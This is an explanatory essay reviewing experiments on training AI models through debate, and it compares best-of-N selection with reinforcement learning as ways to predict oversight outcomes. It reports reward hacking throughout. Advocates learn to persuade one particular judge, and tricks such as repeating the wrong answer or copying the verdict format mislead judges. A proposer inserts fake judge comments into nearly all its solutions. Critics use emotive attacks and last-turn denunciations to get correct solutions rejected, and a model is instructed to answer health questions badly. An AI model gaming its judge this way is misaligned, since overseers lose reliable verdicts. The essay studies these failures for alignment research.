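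Khan and colleagues had seen accuracy fall as consultants improved. The NYU group's preliminary study suggests that training the consultants does not explain why its results differed, because accuracy in consultancy was flat or slightly rising there too, even though most of the variation in strength came from N and the choice of model. The likelier cause is the judge, which both NYU studies had trained not to side with the consultant by default. Before that training, simple tricks also misled the judge. Repeating the question and the wrong answer at the start and end of a speech raised its error rate by 10 points. A similar trick was to end the speech with a line copying the format of the judge's verdict. Fine-tuning removed the effect of the tricks tested.

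Debate training seems to have improved the evidence as well. The fully trained advocate quoted 96% more words than it had before DPO, which fits Khan and colleagues' finding that best-of-N selected arguments with more verified quotations. Word count is a crude measure, though, since in one published transcript a fully trained advocate repeats "It's not big, but" dozens of times in the middle of a quotation. Better evidence comes from an untrained GPT-4o judge. Across stages of training, its win rates for debaters correlated at 0.98 with those from the judge used in training. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to persuade that particular judge.

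### Simulating self-play with nested selection

In these experiments, the experimenter assigned the answers. A developer who trained a model through debate would more likely let it propose its own answer and then keep only that answer. The relevant measure is then the proposer's accuracy, or how often the trained model's own answer is right. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, designed a version of best-of-N in 2026 to predict that accuracy.

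In the full version, the proposer writes 50 solutions to a problem, the critic writes 50 critiques of each solution, and the proposer writes 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge reads every exchange and gives the probability that the solution is correct. This produces a tree of possible debates. The experimenter can make either side stronger by choosing more selectively among the tree's branches.

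For each solution, the program calculates the judge's average score when the critic uses the most damaging of m critiques. It then chooses whichever of n solutions has the highest such average. As with OpenAI's estimator, one pool of samples is enough to calculate the results for every smaller n.

An invented example with two solutions and two critiques of each shows what a critic can do.

| Solution | Judge's score without a critic | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Average over ordinary critiques | Average with a best-of-2 critic |
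|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Optimising against the judge alone favours the wrong solution, but with ordinary critiques the right solution scores higher. Strengthening the critic doubles the gap between the two scores without changing their order, so it does not improve the proposer's accuracy.

Arcadia Alignment's results look similar. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both proposer and critic, and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. On ten programming problems from LiveCodeBench, optimising the proposer against the judge alone raised its win rate and lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Optimising the critic or the rebuttal as well made no detectable difference.

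Results varied more on the other tasks. On grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, optimising against the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, and a rebuttal helped too. On proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, a critic helped, but a rebuttal raised the win rate and lowered accuracy. On code and puzzles, debate did better than giving the proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the debate used, but on proofs it did worse.

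Extra critiques let the program average the judge's score over many ordinary critiques, which makes the score less noisy, and also pick out the most damaging critique. A follow-up comment on the post separates these two effects. It found that averaging had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique had little effect except on programming problems with a rebuttal. So the "ordinary critic" in the main results already benefits from averaging over 50 critiques of each solution. A training run that uses one critique at a time has a much noisier score to learn from.

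### A winning critique with the wrong sum

Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten programming problems. Arcadia Alignment attributes this to stronger critics finding an input on which the program fails. That seems like the kind of evidence a judge needs, but one of the published critiques is less reassuring.

The problem asks how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point on a set of branches joined at a centre. The critique tests an incorrect program on two branches, each one step long. The program's formula gives 6, but the critique puts the correct number at 4. The judge gives the program a score of zero after this critique, and 0.59 after a weaker one that miscalculated the same case as 6.

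The correct number is 5. The first step reaches one of the branch ends. Each later attempt to reach the other end takes two steps, back to the centre and out again, and succeeds half the time, so reaching it takes an average of two attempts, or four steps. The critique was right that the program fails but wrong about the correct answer. Arcadia Alignment counts the critique as a success, and it did lead to the right verdict. But the judge accepted a false calculation, and could presumably be just as convinced by one about a program that works.

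### How far the proxy can be trusted

Arcadia Alignment gives two reasons to think that best-of-10 applies enough optimisation pressure to be informative about training. The proposer's win rate rose by more than 20 points, far more than one step of RL would achieve, and in some settings the proposer began to exploit the judge. Both observations are about the strength of the optimisation, and they don't show that training would change the proposer's behaviour in the same way.

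The post also describes success under best-of-N as "necessary but not sufficient" for RL to work with a given protocol. Success isn't sufficient because training goes further and may find tricks that work across many questions. The claim that it is necessary is more doubtful. Suppose a critic finds the decisive flaw in a solution once in a thousand attempts. A pool of 50 critiques would contain it only 5% of the time, so selection would usually show no benefit, while training might make such critiques common. On one programming problem, even the best-of-10 critic couldn't find an input that broke the program, and optimising the critic made the proposer less accurate. Failure under best-of-N is therefore a good reason to doubt the protocol only if the model can already, at least occasionally, do what the protocol needs.

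The main experiments also used only 28 questions. With only ten programming problems, a large change on one can move the average by several points. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong, which gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong solution. But they found the same general trends on 30 randomly chosen questions and with other advocates and judges, so the benefit of adding a critic is fairly credible. The evidence that optimising the critic adds nothing is weaker, because the estimates become noisier as the critic gets more selective, and the researchers acknowledge that the method can't detect small gains.

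The critics also wrote without a private scratchpad, to save money. They often alleged several flaws and realised that these weren't flaws before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust them. A critic that could think first might gain more from optimisation.

Even with these savings, one question took about 52,500 calls to the advocates and cost about $500. Another group, which trained a smaller open model through debate in 2026, estimated that a 100-step run cost $250. Nested selection therefore isn't always cheaper than training, but it is cheap compared with training a frontier model, and it works on models that outsiders can't train.

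### When the critic learns too

That second group trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose and criticise solutions to competition mathematics problems, with a much weaker Llama model as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training and ended higher than when it trained against the judge alone, but lower than when it trained on the right answers. With a stronger judge, the three kinds of training gave similar results. These were single runs, so the differences may partly be chance.

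The critic learned to exploit the judge by attacking every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 steps in that version, the weak judge was rejecting more and more correct solutions.

The proposer could keep improving while the judge got worse because the proposer only needs right answers to earn more reward than wrong ones. A judge that accepts 10% of right solutions and 1% of wrong ones is terrible, yet a right solution still earns ten times the reward on average. A study that measures only the judge's accuracy could therefore reject a protocol that trains good proposers, and one that measures only the proposer's accuracy could miss the harm to the judge.

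Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of those problems, and think this is why Elasky and colleagues had to limit how long it could reason. Their own 2026 experiment used harder problems and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Unlike Elasky and colleagues, they used the judge's verdicts for training. The judge voted eight times on each solution, so a proposer that won six votes received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

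When the proposer trained against the judge alone, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is less certain than the paper's 99.9% probability suggests, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, a limitation noted in the paper. According to the paper, the stability matters more than the gain, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

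The proposer trained without a critic is an example of compounding. It learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. Kenton and colleagues also found that models trained on a fifth of the problems learned to win the judge's approval on new problems more easily than they learned to solve them. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Best-of-N can't reveal this kind of transfer because it works on one question at a time.

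Debate only worked after adjustment, however. In preliminary runs the critic's arguments grew longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge favoured long arguments, as Khan and colleagues' judge had. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words fixed the problem, but it may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Even with the limits, critics used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. Kenton and colleagues had instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions, but those critics also learned to attack, because the reward influenced them more than the instruction did.

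Kenton and colleagues aren't very worried about a dishonest critic in itself. They would discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer, so they compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. They are more worried that limiting the critic could hide real flaws from the judge.

### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic was good enough, whereas Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer was essential. In their preliminary runs, training the proposer in debates with a fixed critic did no better than training it against the judge alone.

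These findings can both be right. A critic and judge that don't change form a fixed source of reward, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that enough optimisation will find flaws in any such source. Best-of-10 may apply too little optimisation for the proposer to get past the critic. Arcadia Alignment raises the same possibility, and in some of its experiments the proposer's accuracy was beginning to fall at the highest levels of selection.

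The evidence from training is limited, though. Kenton and colleagues cover both unchanging critics and debates that allowed draws in a single sentence, without figures. Their unchanging critic may also have been worse at the task. A fair test would train one proposer against an unchanging critic and another against a learning one, with both critics starting from the same model.

The two studies' findings are more consistent on rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in letting the proposer answer the critic when they used their normal judge. When they stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its verdict to fewer than fifty words, a rebuttal made up for much of the harm. Arcadia Alignment's judge also replied without reasoning, in a single word, so the benefit Arcadia found from rebuttals on code and puzzles is consistent with Kenton and colleagues' result for the weakened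 judge.

### Training that barely changes the model

Training can also fail before the advocates learn to exploit anything. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried training models with a more elaborate protocol called prover-estimator debate. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover picks the one whose probability it rates as least accurate, and the process repeats until a trusted model can check what remains. The aim is to stop an advocate from hiding a flaw in a step too hard for anyone to check.

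Guan and Hou used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions from QuALITY. The smallest prover mostly received negative rewards, and its KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat, so training had hardly changed how it wrote. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%. The larger models did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn.

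The results don't really support that diagnosis, because a prover that has barely changed can't show where the incentives lead. It also updated only about 20 times in 100 rounds. In the sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the larger ones, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50%. A small best-of-N trial would have been useful, since there is little point in training on a reward that can't pick out the better breakdowns among 50 samples. Guan and Hou now recommend a similar check, measuring the quality of the breakdowns from prompting alone before starting RL.

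Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found a different obstacle. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to answer every question wrongly, then trained it through debate while instructing it to answer "A" to every health question. Its accuracy largely recovered on other topics, but it recovered much more slowly on health questions, especially with longer debates.

The judge usually penalised the model's attempts to answer badly, so the model wasn't deceiving it. The health answers suffered because improvement on other topics no longer carried over to them, and health questions made up only about 14% of the training. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy on both kinds of question recovered at the same rate. Without the instruction to answer badly, training on other topics improved the health answers almost as much as training on health questions did. Best-of-N couldn't have predicted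 any of this, because it never uses what works on one question to improve the answer to another.

### What selection anticipated and what it missed

Only the QuALITY studies applied selection and training to the same kind of advocate with the same judge. The other rows compare experiments with different models, judges and tasks.

| Effect | With selection | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates win more often | Yes | Yes |
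| Better debaters make a fixed judge more accurate on QuALITY | Yes, in two of three studies | Yes in one study, no clear effect in another |
| Better consultants make the judge less accurate on QuALITY | Yes, but not with a trained judge | No, with a trained judge |
| Optimising against the judge alone lowers the proposer's accuracy | On code, but not on puzzles | Yes with Gemini, no with Qwen |
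| Adding a critic helps the proposer | Yes | Yes, though not with a stronger judge in the Qwen runs |
| A rebuttal helps the proposer | On code and puzzles, but not on proofs | Only with a weakened judge |
| Strengthening the critic matters | No detectable gain | Apparently essential with Gemini |
| The critic learns to get right solutions rejected | Not reported | Yes |
| One trick spreads to nearly every question | Selection can't show this | Yes |

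Selection predicted the effects of training best when a single advocate faced a fixed judge. Most of its failures involve a critic that learns or a trick that spreads, both of which take many steps to develop. Arcadia Alignment expects the shape of its curves to be a better guide to training than their height, citing Gao and colleagues' finding that best-of-N and RL follow similar paths but RL goes further. It adds that the correspondence is less straightforward when two players are learning.

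Nested selection could give earlier warning of at least one of the missed effects. Each tree contains both right and wrong solutions, with the judge's score after every critique, so an experimenter could plot how often the judge rejects right solutions as the critic becomes more selective. If that rate rises steeply, the critic is already learning to win without finding real mistakes, even if the proposer's accuracy hasn't changed.
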